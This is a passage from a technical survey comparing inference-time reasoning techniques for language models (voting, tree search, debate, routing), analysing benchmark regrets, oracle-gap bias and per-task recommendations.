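| Rubik's Cube | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
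| **Average, each task equal** | 11.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| **Average, each family equal** | 12.1 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| **Worst task** | 62.0 | 63.0 | 32.2 |

Voting is the best fixed choice on average under both weightings, but its lead over tree search is tiny. If the difference between the two on each task has a standard error of about 4 points, the average difference over eleven tasks has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The lead also depends on the estimate for HotPotQA. If voting did no better than a single chain on that task, tree search would have the lower average when every task counts equally, by less than a tenth of a point.

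Someone who cares most about avoiding a disaster would choose tree search, whose worst loss is half as large as voting's.

The near-tie depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Without Game of 24, voting's average regret falls to about 2 points and tree search's rises to almost 9. Without ProntoQA, tree search leads by more than 2 points. The better choice depends on the weight given to algorithmic tasks. If the other four families share the remaining weight equally, tree search is better once algorithmic tasks exceed about 22% of the work. Equal weight per family gives them 20%, but very few people who use language models spend a fifth of their time on tasks like number puzzles and bin packing.

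About 96% of voting's total regret comes from those two algorithmic tasks. Using tree search for them and voting for everything else would have left an average regret of 0.3 points. This rule relies partly on hindsight, since it was derived from the same scores used to test it. But the losses are concentrated in tasks that a user could recognise in advance.

Voting and tree search were further apart with GPT-4o. Voting beat tree search on AQuA, ProntoQA, StrategyQA, bin packing, Blocksworld and Calendar Plan by a combined 115 points. On Game of 24, tree search beat a single chain by 48 points. The results from two strong models thus support the weak claim that neither technique dominates, but they lead to different conclusions about whether voting is a good default.

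The techniques had unequal budgets, so these regrets compare them only at the settings tested. Measuring regret against the best of three noisy scores for each task makes every technique's regret look slightly larger than it is.

### Eight models on two kinds of question

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty report the largest study to conclude that no strategy universally dominates. They generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters, using questions from the 2024 AIME, both 2025 AIME papers and GPQA Diamond.

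The study compared voting with three other techniques. First finish search runs N chains in parallel, stops when k have finished, and votes among those k. Last finish search lets all N finish and votes among the k longest. Beam search keeps the N partial texts to which the model assigns the highest probability. Unlike the search in Tree of Thoughts, it doesn't evaluate whether a partial solution looks correct.

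The choice between short and long chains depends on which kind is more often right. Agarwal and colleagues divided the questions into easy and hard halves, and each model's chains into short and long. To keep difficulty from distorting the result, they used only questions for which a model had produced both kinds. The table gives the accuracy of individual chains.

| Model | Group | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
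|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Short-horizon | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B | Short-horizon | 91% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| DAPO-32B | Short-horizon | 80% | 54% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Long-horizon | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Long-horizon | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |
| R1-32B | Long-horizon | 92% | 62% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | Non-reasoning | 90% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Non-reasoning | 47% | 22% | 12% | 6% |

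Short chains were more accurate on easy questions for every model. Long-horizon and short-horizon models differ only on hard questions, where long-horizon models are supposed to benefit from longer chains. Qwen3-32B clearly benefits, but R1-32B gains only one point, and two of the short-horizon models are equally accurate with short and long chains. The paper attributes the split mainly to the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training. That doesn't easily explain R1-32B, which learned from R1's outputs but falls in the opposite group from R1.

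Token limits may also have made long chains look worse. Qwen3-235B could write only 5,000 tokens per answer, which is short for an AIME problem, so some of its long chains may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

Wider beams either failed to help or reduced accuracy. R1 and QwQ-32B got sharply worse when the beam held more than two partial texts. Qwen3-235B solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME with a beam of eight and 83.3% with a vote over eight chains, using a similar number of tokens. A text that the model assigns high probability to at every step evidently isn't more likely to be right. This is good evidence against ranking by probability, but it doesn't test tree search with a useful evaluator.

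The paper's practical advice is much more uniform than its headline suggests. When compute is plentiful, it recommends voting over as many chains as possible for all three groups of models, on both easy and hard questions. The advice differs between groups only when compute is scarce. The paper then recommends first finish search with k = 1 for short-horizon and non-reasoning models, and a single chain for long-horizon models.

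Voting looks even stronger when measured by regret. Its average regret is 0.7 points, compared with 9.0 for last finish search, 10.1 for first finish search and 11.7 for beam search. Across the 32 combinations of eight models and four tests, voting was best or tied for best in 25. It lost by one AIME problem in four of the other seven and by one to three of GPQA's 198 questions in the remaining three, margins too small to reliably show that another technique was better.

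With the same chains, voting also matched or beat last finish search in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception is DeepSeek-Chat on the second 2025 paper, where last finish search solved four problems and voting solved three. Formally, that one-problem difference means voting does not dominate.

The stronger argument for variety is that some techniques use fewer tokens, but the token counts for first finish search look too low. For QwQ-32B, the paper reports 10,400 total tokens per question, with a longest sequence of 9,600. If eight chains run until one finishes at 9,600 tokens, they generate about 77,000 in total, so the reported figure seems to leave out most of the text in the seven unfinished chains. Voting used 106,000 tokens, so the real saving would be a little over a quarter instead of 90%. First finish search roughly halves the wait, so it is attractive when time is short, but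 the paper's low-compute advice is doubtful if compute means total tokens.

The study covers only competition mathematics and multiple-choice science, so its results can't establish a claim about all kinds of reasoning. It includes no planning, formal deduction or search puzzles, where Sys2Bench found the largest differences. It also used thirty billion tokens on only 258 questions, so its results are much more precise for those questions than for similar ones.

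### The no-free-lunch theorem

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) showed that all search algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. This sounds as if it proves, without any experiments, that no technique dominates.

In their setting, a problem is a function f that assigns a value to each member of a finite set of candidates. An algorithm checks m different candidates and sees their values, d. For any two algorithms A and B,

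Σ_f P(d | f, m, A) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, B),

where the sum runs over every possible function. Since the values seen are equally distributed, so is any score based on them.

For example, suppose there are three candidate answers, x, y and z, and each may be right or wrong, which makes eight possible problems. An algorithm that checks any two answers, in any order, finds a right one in six of the eight problems. Learning that x is wrong gives no information about y, because y is still right in exactly half of the remaining problems.

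The proof needs several premises, and inference-time techniques violate most of them.

The theorem requires every function to count equally, but real tasks have structure that most functions lack. In Game of 24, the rules of arithmetic decide which expressions equal 24. The theorem's average gives the same weight to a version in which 4 + 9 + 10 + 13 counts as 24 and (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) doesn't, and to every other way of scrambling the answers. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that the result holds for an equal average over a smaller set of problems only if the set includes all such rearrangements, which no benchmark does.

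The algorithm must also have no information about the function except the values it has checked. A language model reads the question, which describes the function, and has learned from training which answers tend to be right, so its first guess at a word problem is far better than a random number.

The theorem applies only if each check returns the true value. Voting never checks an answer, and Tree of Thoughts relies on the model's own ratings, which can be wrong. The theorem also doesn't directly cover how to aggregate unchecked answers.

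Finally, the theorem measures search only by the number of different candidates checked. Repeats don't add to that number and carry no information, whereas voting works by counting repeats, each of which takes tokens to generate.

One technique can dominate another if the set of problems is restricted. Suppose that z is never right, which leaves four of the eight problems. Checking x and y finds a right answer in three of them, checking z and y finds one in two, and the first procedure succeeds whenever the second does. People likewise ask language models about only a tiny fraction of all conceivable problems, and whether some technique dominates on that fraction is an empirical question. The reversal between Game of 24 and Blocksworld is much better evidence on that question than the theorem is.

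### The case for a near-universal default

The opposing view is that the lack of a dominant technique hardly matters, because voting or a long chain of thought that the model was trained to produce is nearly always close to the best available choice.

The case for voting rests on its performance against more elaborate techniques at equal compute. No technique was reliably better than voting in any of Mirzaei's 36 comparisons, and voting's losses in the data from Agarwal and colleagues are trivial. Both studies used questions with short answers that a program can compare, which suits voting. Voting's 63-point loss on Game of 24 shows that the case fails for at least one ordinary model on search puzzles.

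The case for a trained long chain is stronger in some ways. In Sys2Bench, a single response from o1 matched or beat Llama 405B with the best of its three techniques on ten of the eleven tasks. The exception was ProntoQA, where o1 was about 17 points behind, possibly because of its prompts. Choosing o1 every time would have scored an average of 1.6 points lower than choosing the best of the four options on each task. That average includes the two algorithmic tasks on which voting failed.

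However, o1 and Llama 405B are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the long chain. It is stronger evidence for choosing a reasoning model than for giving that model only one attempt. A user can also combine the two defaults by voting over several long chains.

Balachandran and colleagues found that the advantages of inference-time scaling shrink as problems become more complex. This limits what a long chain can achieve, but a long chain is a bad default only if an alternative with the same budget does better on the same complex problems.

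One reliable loss is enough to show that a technique doesn't dominate, but showing that it is a good default requires evidence that it doesn't lose by much on any important kind of task. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because the whole confidence interval for the loss has to lie below a margin chosen in advance.

That takes a lot of questions. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and the default and its rival have the same true accuracy but disagree on 10% of the questions. A paired test at the usual 5% level would need about 1,500 questions per task to have an 80% chance of passing.

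Researchers would have to fix the default before the test, including the number of chains at each budget, the temperature and the tie-breaking rule. Hariri and colleagues treat the prompt, sampling settings and stopping rule as parts of the system under evaluation. Without those details, "voting" could refer to many systems with different scores.

The most informative test would use a current reasoning model and several tasks from each family, leaving out tasks the model already solves almost every time. It would compare one long chain, a vote over several chains, and a search with a good evaluator, all using the same measured amount of compute. If search still did much better on algorithmic puzzles, the case for a universal default would fail for reasoning models too. If the default's losses stayed within the margin in all five families, no technique would dominate, but most users could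 safely ignore that.

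## Choosing a technique for each task

If voting is best for some problems and tree search for others, a system that chooses well between them should beat both. A router is a rule or model that makes this choice, either for a whole task or for each problem. Researchers often estimate the possible gain with an oracle, an imaginary router that picks a successful technique whenever there is one. The oracle gap is the oracle's score minus the best single technique's score.

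### How luck inflates the oracle gap

Hu and colleagues ran a single chain, a vote over three chains and a debate once each on their 300 MuSiQue questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored highest, at 43.7%, but at least one of the three techniques was right on 57.7% of the questions. The difference, or oracle gap, was 14.0 points with Llama and 13.7 with Ministral 8B.

No router could gain that much, because the oracle's score also counts lucky runs. Suppose two techniques each have a 50% chance of solving every problem, independently. A router will score 50% on average whichever one it picks. But if a researcher runs both once, at least one will be right on 75% of the problems on average, which is the oracle's score. The 25-point gap is entirely due to luck, and two runs of the same technique would produce it too.

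More generally, let p(A, x) be the chance that technique A solves problem x. A router that commits to one technique before seeing any answers can score at most

R(x) = max_A p(A, x),

while an oracle that looks at one independent run of each technique scores

U(x) = 1 − Π_A (1 − p(A, x)).

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, estimated both quantities for a choice among eleven open models, using 30 answers from each model to every question. U exceeded R by an average of 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA Diamond. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, so their answers varied little. Luck would probably add more at a temperature of 0.7, which is common for voting and debate.

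A system with a perfect checker can achieve U by running every technique and keeping a correct answer. Because this requires a run of every technique, the fair comparison is with the same number of runs of the best technique.

Averaging several runs before picking the best technique reduces the bias slowly. With the two 50% techniques, the oracle's apparent score is 75% after one run of each, 59% after ten and 53% after a hundred. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, show that the bias is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. With ten runs of each of 21 models on 16 benchmarks, they found that the uncorrected oracle overstated accuracy by up to 8.7%. After correction, picking the best model for each question still raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. Although several of the researchers work at Martian, which sells routing,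 the corrected gap suggests that models have different strengths. Techniques applied to one model probably differ less.

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), found this bias in competitions between programs that solve logic problems, where it exaggerated the oracle gap by about 15% on one set. They recommend using the highest average any program achieves on each problem as the upper bound. Choosing with one set of runs and scoring with another also helps. When Bahuguna picked the best number of votes for each GPQA question, the apparent gain over a single chain was 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Tests on separate samples suggest that 10 to 12 points is more realistic.

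### What a router can observe

In practice, a router can only use information available before the correct answer is known. Determining the type of task takes almost no compute, since the user often knows it and a small classifier can otherwise predict it from the question.

It seems much harder to tell from a question's text which choice suits that particular question. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers that choose among models, most of them by reading only the question. Even the best was 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark, and the top five differed by an average of 0.22 points. A simple method that looks up similar training questions did about as well as any. The routers had mostly learned which models were good overall, and ten times as much training data, larger networks and further training together added 1.24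 points on average.

Luck doesn't seem to explain most of that gap. Scoring each model by the majority of ten answers instead of by one lowered the oracle's score on one benchmark only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This is a partial test, though, because it treats a model that is right six times in ten as always right.

Checking whether a few samples agree takes more compute, but the samples can also serve as votes. Bahuguna's rule, which stops early when the first eight samples mostly agree, needed fewer samples than a fixed vote over 64. But its accuracy was within half a point of what a fixed vote with the same average number of samples would probably score. None of the 22 versions tested was meaningfully better than voting.

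The model's confidence is easy to obtain if the provider returns token probabilities, but it can be very misleading. In Bahuguna's tests, half of the Qwen chains that disagreed with the most common answer gave their own letter at least 700 million times the probability of any other. A chain has usually argued for an answer before it gives the letter, so the last token mostly repeats that conclusion. Across the whole test, right answers were somewhat more likely to have high confidence than wrong ones. This did not hold among different answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting.

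Asking the model directly can be even less informative. For the 127 questions on which all three votes agreed, Hu and colleagues told Llama to give one reason why its answer might be wrong and then keep or change the answer. Llama changed every answer, including 66 that were right. The prompt may have caused this by demanding a reason for doubt, but the replies were useless for routing.

A router can also consider how busy the server is. Jacobson and Xie (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, measure how long the first batch of samples takes and use that to decide whether another is worth the wait. In simulations, this matched the quality of drawing a fixed number of samples while lowering a combined measure of samples and time. The choice of technique also affects delay, because samples can run in parallel while beam search must proceed step by step. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time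 Compute* (2025) accounts for this when choosing a technique and its settings for each question.

### Allocating computation by difficulty

The best-known study of choosing a technique by problem difficulty is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It had a version of Google's PaLM 2 attempt each of 500 competition problems 2,048 times, sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model succeeded, and compared techniques at each level.

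One experiment compared best-of-N with beam search, both guided by the same trained verifier. Beam search was better with few samples but often fell behind with many. On the two easiest difficulty levels, more samples made beam search worse, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Neither made much progress on the hardest level.

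The other experiment used a model trained to revise wrong answers. The model did best on easy problems when it used all its computation for successive revisions, and on harder ones when it divided the computation between revisions and fresh attempts. Snell and colleagues chose the best setting for each difficulty level on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. With revisions, this method beat best-of-N while using as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256.

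That saving does not count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, eight times the largest search budget. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They also tried estimating difficulty without an answer key, by averaging the verifier's scores, but this used the same 2,048 samples. The study therefore shows that knowing a problem's difficulty is useful, but not whether it is useful enough to justify the computation needed to estimate it. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) tries to avoid this initial computation by estimating difficulty while answering and moving computation between questions as the estimates change.

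The best technique for a task on one model may not be the best on another. In tests by Yu, Li and Wang, beam search fell furthest behind independent sampling on the hardest problems, almost the reverse of what Snell and colleagues found. The likely reason is that the best strategy depends heavily on the model and the verifier as well as on difficulty, as *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found.

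Wunderlich and colleagues measured how much extra computation helps at each level of difficulty. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer each of their 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions 20 times, and called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were right and hard if fewer than 25% were. The table shows results averaged across voting, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents.

| Computation, relative to one chain | Easy | Medium | Hard |
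|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1 to 5 times | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 15 to 20 times | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| Total gain, in points | 2.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

The first increase in computation produced more than half of each gain, so going from 5 to 20 times the computation is hard to justify at any difficulty level. Extra computation removed 39% of the errors on easy questions but only 10% on hard ones, so someone who needs very few errors may still want it for easy questions.

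Part of the gain on hard questions may be due to chance. If the single-chain scores come from the same 20 runs used to sort the questions, the hard group includes some questions that scored low only by chance and would score higher in new runs even with the same technique. A router also can't sort questions this way, because that requires an answer key and about as much computation as the most compute-intensive techniques.

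### When to debate and when to check again

Hu and colleagues tested whether the split among three votes can show when to hold a debate. The table gives the results for Llama on MuSiQue.

| The three votes | Questions | Vote is right | Debate corrects | Debate spoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 |

They conclude that disagreement among the three votes shows where debate is unlikely to do harm, but not where it is useful. When all three votes differed, debate turned only two correct answers into wrong ones. But 31 of the 47 answers it corrected were on questions where at least two votes agreed, and on those questions it also made 35 correct answers wrong. A rule based only on the votes can't separate those 31 questions from the 35.

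Debate may have been safe simply because voting was right on only about 12 of the 74 questions where all votes differed, which left few right answers for debate to turn wrong. With Ministral, debate turned nine of about 18 right answers wrong in the same situation, so it can't be called safe for that model.

A rule that holds a debate only when all three votes differ scored 45.0% with Llama, against 43.7% for always debating. With Ministral it scored 50.7%, against 49.0% for always voting. Neither gain is statistically significant, and they close only 11% and 19% of the gap to an oracle that chooses between voting and debate. With Llama, the rule is also cheaper than always debating. At the prices in the study, 10,000 questions cost about $13 with voting and $32 with debate. Voting on all of them and then debating a quarter should cost about $21, though the paper puts it at $16.

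*Think Again or Think Longer?* studies whether to accept a first answer or make a second call to check it. A small model, trained on the outcomes of 2,000 competition problems, predicts from the first attempt whether checking would correct it. Qwen3-4B generated the answers, with a limit of 4,096 tokens on the first attempt.

| Policy | MATH-500 | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first answer | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
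| Always check | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| No check, but a limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Selective checking was at least as accurate as always checking, used fewer tokens and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. But letting the model finish its first attempt worked just as well and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH-500. Many first attempts had reached the token limit before finishing. On GSM8K, checking raised accuracy on the 38 unfinished attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it on the finished ones from 95.7% to 94.6%. Using a simple formula to decide which attempts to check, based on features such as length and whether the attempt had finished, worked almost as well as using the trained model. Any router that offers a second attempt should therefore be compared with a baseline that allows a longer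 first attempt.

### Choosing tools and whole procedures

Tools can supply facts that no amount of sampling would produce, but they take time. In Ghoshal and Al-Bustami's test on historical events, planning with database queries took GPT-4o about 26 extra minutes for each additional right answer. GPT-4o mini did better with a simple Wikipedia search than with the database. On a second task, writing persuasive replies to Reddit posts, a single response without tools worked best, and GPT-4o mini passed 75% of the time in about six seconds. Both results are tentative because each score comes from 40 examples, half of which the researchers had used for tuning, and because a reply passed if it shared enough words with a human one.

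*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan et al., 2026) compared six techniques on ten benchmarks with four models, including GPT-5. In one technique, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct raised GPT-5's score from 28% to 72% on GAIA, whose questions often require web searches. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step lowered its score on HumanEval programming problems from 85% to 70%.

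A router that chose a technique from the text of each question averaged 53.1% over the four models, compared with 50.3% for the best fixed technique. When the models chose their own techniques, only GPT-5 benefited. The paper reports an oracle gap of 17.1 points, although its results for the separate models imply 19 or 20. Because each technique was run only once per question, some of that gap is luck.

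Part of the router's gain may come from avoiding techniques that break down. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% on MATH-500 when it answered directly and 12% with ReAct, which looks more like a fault in the tool loop or the answer format than a failure of reasoning. Only four of the six techniques had web search, so the router's choice of technique often determined whether the model could search the web.

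*Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the choice beyond a fixed list of techniques. GPT-6 writes new procedures as programs, tests them on sample questions, revises them and stores them in a library for later tasks. The procedures call small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. On 30 benchmarks, they averaged 74.7% and cost 39% less than a baseline that averaged 74.0%. For each benchmark, the baseline used whichever of 108 combinations of technique and model setting was most accurate on the training questions.

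With 200 test questions per benchmark, the accuracies are effectively equal, so the meaningful difference is in cost. The baseline's selection among the 108 combinations did not account for cost, and a cheaper combination may often have been nearly as accurate. Some of Strategist's wins came from simple baseline procedures that it found during its search. The reported cost covers only the small models and excludes the cost of using GPT-6 to design the procedures.

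### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

A router that has learned from one kind of task may choose badly on another. The selective checker transferred from MATH to GSM8K without changes, but both are mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, always checking lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. A good router should skip the check on this kind of task, but the paper doesn't report how its router did there.

*CounterRoute* (2026) is a better test of transfer. It trains Qwen3-8B to choose between reasoning at length and answering directly, using only mathematics and instruction-following problems, and also tests it on programming, science, general knowledge and commonsense. Across nine benchmarks, the model scored 79.1% when it chose and 78.8% when it always reasoned. Choosing cut the median response by about a quarter, from 534 words to 400, although training changed the model's weights.

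Lu, Xu and colleagues tested Strategist on ten held-out benchmarks, where it reused procedures from its library with no new search. Average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.4%. Strategist still used up to 300 labelled questions from each benchmark to pick a procedure, and its largest gains were expensive. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it gained 12 points but cost 32 times as much as the baseline. The procedures also appeared to work well on GPT-5, but the reported gain of 189% on AQuA implies that the baseline scored below 35%. Llama 405B reached 86% on the same test by voting, so the GPT-5 baseline probably failed for technical reasons.

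### Could a router dominate?

A router is itself an inference-time technique, so the claim that no technique dominates might hold among voting, debate and tree search but fail when the comparison includes a good router.

Routing has a precedent in programs that solve logic problems. According to *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018), a router called SATzilla won several first places in the field's main competitions in 2009 and 2012. The organisers barred such combinations of solvers for several years to keep attention on individual solvers, and later gave them a separate track.

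Strict dominance is difficult for a router because choosing a technique uses tokens. Suppose one technique is best for every problem in some task. A router that has b tokens and uses s of them to choose has only b − s left for that technique. It will score lower than the technique alone whenever those s tokens would have improved the answer. A router can avoid most of this loss if the samples it uses to choose also count as votes. It could also fall slightly short of dominance and still have the lowest regret.

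To make a convincing case for a router, researchers would have to fix it in advance, test it on task families it wasn't tuned on, and compare it with the best fixed technique at the same total cost. That total should include the samples used for each decision, any abandoned attempts and a share of the cost of building the router. The share per question falls as the router handles more questions. If designing a procedure costs $200 and saves a tenth of a cent per question, it recovers that cost after 200,000 questions.

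None of these routers has met that standard. Selective checking used more compute than a longer first attempt, and the gains from the voting rule could be due to chance. Strategist used less compute than its baseline on most benchmarks, but it was 4 to 5 points less accurate on a medical exam and the 2024 AIME.

### A first choice for each kind of task

Someone with a few hundred labelled examples can measure the options directly. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a software library that runs many techniques and reports the quality of their results and the compute they use. Without such a test, one can choose a starting point based on the properties of the task. If several rows of the table apply, the highest should usually come first.

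| Property of the task | First choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program can solve it | Have the model write the program or translate the problem for one | Sakana's Fugu models wrote programs that solved all 300 test cubes, while every technique in Sys2Bench failed on almost all of its cubes |
| The answer depends on facts the model lacks | A search or database tool, if the delay is acceptable | ReAct raised GPT-5 from 28% to 72% on GAIA in the tests of Zhou and colleagues |
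| A program can check a finished answer | Sample until an answer passes | In Game of 24, 49% of puzzles had a right answer among 100 chains, but voting solved 9% |
| Early mistakes are fatal, each step has few options, and only an ordinary model is available | Tree search, if the model can judge partial solutions | Llama 405B solved 69% of Game of 24 puzzles with tree search and 6% with voting, but Llama 8B solved 1% with tree search |
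| Many dependent steps, with a reasoning model available | One chain with enough room to finish | Doubling the token limit raised MATH-500 accuracy from 59% to 76% in *Think Again or Think Longer?* |
| A short answer that no program can check | A vote over several chains, if one isn't accurate enough | Voting was best or tied in 25 of 32 comparisons by Agarwal and colleagues |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with computation to spare | Mixture-of-agents, after a trial against voting | It led voting by 71.4% to 68.7% in the tests of Wunderlich and colleagues, who tried many settings |
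| Commonsense questions with few steps | One short chain | On CommonsenseQA, a vote over five chains added 1.9 points for five times the tokens |
| Open-ended writing | One draft from a prompt that states every requirement | On CommonGen-Hard, such a draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1 |
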